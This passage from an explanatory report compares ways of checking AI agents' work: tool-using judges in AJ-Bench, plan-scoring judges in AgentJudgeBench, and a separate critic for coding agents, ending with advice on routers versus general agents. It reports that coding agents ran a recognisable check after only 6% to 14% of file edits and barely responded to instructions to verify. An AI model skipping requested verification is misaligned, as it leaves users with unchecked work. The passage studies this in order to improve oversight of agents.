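Two of these designs rely on judges that open files and run code. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by comparing the same models, with and without tools, as judges of 516 attempts at search, data and office tasks. In the data and office tasks, judges with tools could inspect the files or database the agent left behind. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate on a scale of 0 to 100.

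| Task | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini with tools | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 61 | 66 | 64 | 72 |
| Deep web search | 68 | 76 | 63 | 82 |
| File systems | 60 | 68 | 60 | 73 |
| Databases | 66 | 67 | 66 | 73 |
| Presentations | 45 | 76 | 58 | 83 |
| Word documents | 48 | 72 | 70 | 79 |
| Spreadsheets | 64 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 59 | 72 | 64 | 77 |

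Tools helped both models on every type of task. The gain was largest on presentations, presumably because a description of an agent's clicks is a poor substitute for looking at the finished slides. The office results come from only 104 attempts, including 24 for Word documents.

F1 can also make a weak judge look good. If half the attempts succeeded, a judge that accepted every attempt would score 67. The file and database attempts were roughly balanced, so GPT-5 mini's scores of 68 and 67 with tools may be little better than that.

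Using a stronger model can help more than adding tools. Gemini 3 Pro without tools averaged 75, which beat GPT-5 mini with tools and came within about two points of DeepSeek with tools. Shi and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools. They found that allowing DeepSeek more turns to investigate improved its verdicts, but giving either model more time to reason did not reliably help.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of plans made up of tool calls, such as looking up a customer and then issuing a refund. The judges could read the plans but not run the calls. A program scored each plan against a reference for its choice of tools, their inputs, their order and how much of the request they covered. The researchers then measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's.

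On the hardest requests, when the judges could not see the reference, Verma and colleagues report that all six levelled off at 77% to 82%, regardless of size. Their detailed results vary more than this:

| Model that wrote the plans | Lowest-scoring judge | Highest-scoring judge |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 84.6% |
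| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% |

The scores depended much more on which generator wrote the plan than on which judge scored it. Part of the plateau came from the prompt, which made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised the average by 4 to 6 points for the two smallest generators, but by at most 1 point for the others. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one.

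These results suggest that a larger judge won't necessarily solve the problem if it can only read the tool calls. No judge in the study could run them, so the results don't show whether doing so would solve it.

### Does a general agent make the router unnecessary?

The best argument for dropping the router is that a mixed answer rarely fits its labels. An agent that finds the right figures in the market report can then check how the formula uses them, whereas a router has to assign that check in advance. VeriHarness used the same procedure for reports, spreadsheets and code, and improved all of them. VerifiAgent also chose sensible tools without a separate router, although a simple rule could have made most of the same choices.

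However, an agent that has every tool may not use them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* that coding agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files. Telling them to verify their work had small and inconsistent effects. A separate critic that could run its own checks and send back its findings helped more, raising the average share of tasks solved by 6 to 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 4 to 7 on SWE-bench Verified. It increased costs by at most 25%.

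The critic succeeded without a router, but it only had to check coding work. On more varied work, VeriHarness did much better with its skills than without them. Many of those skills are for a particular kind of output, with separate instructions for settling disputes about written answers, spreadsheets and code changes. The agent still does part of the router's job because it has to choose the right instructions, but it can change that choice after seeing the evidence.

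A separate router is easier to justify when a system handles many simple claims, because sending each one to an agent would be wasteful if a lookup or a short calculation could settle it. A router can also guarantee that certain checks always run, whereas an agent might skip them. None of these studies compared a claim-by-claim router with a general agent on the same mixed answers, so we don't know which would catch more mistakes for the same money.

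For an occasional market report, a capable agent with a written list of common mistakes is probably the better choice, because building a router would take more work than it saved. If the company receives hundreds of similar reports, it could turn the checks the agent keeps repeating into fixed programs. Recalculating the growth rate would be a good first choice.
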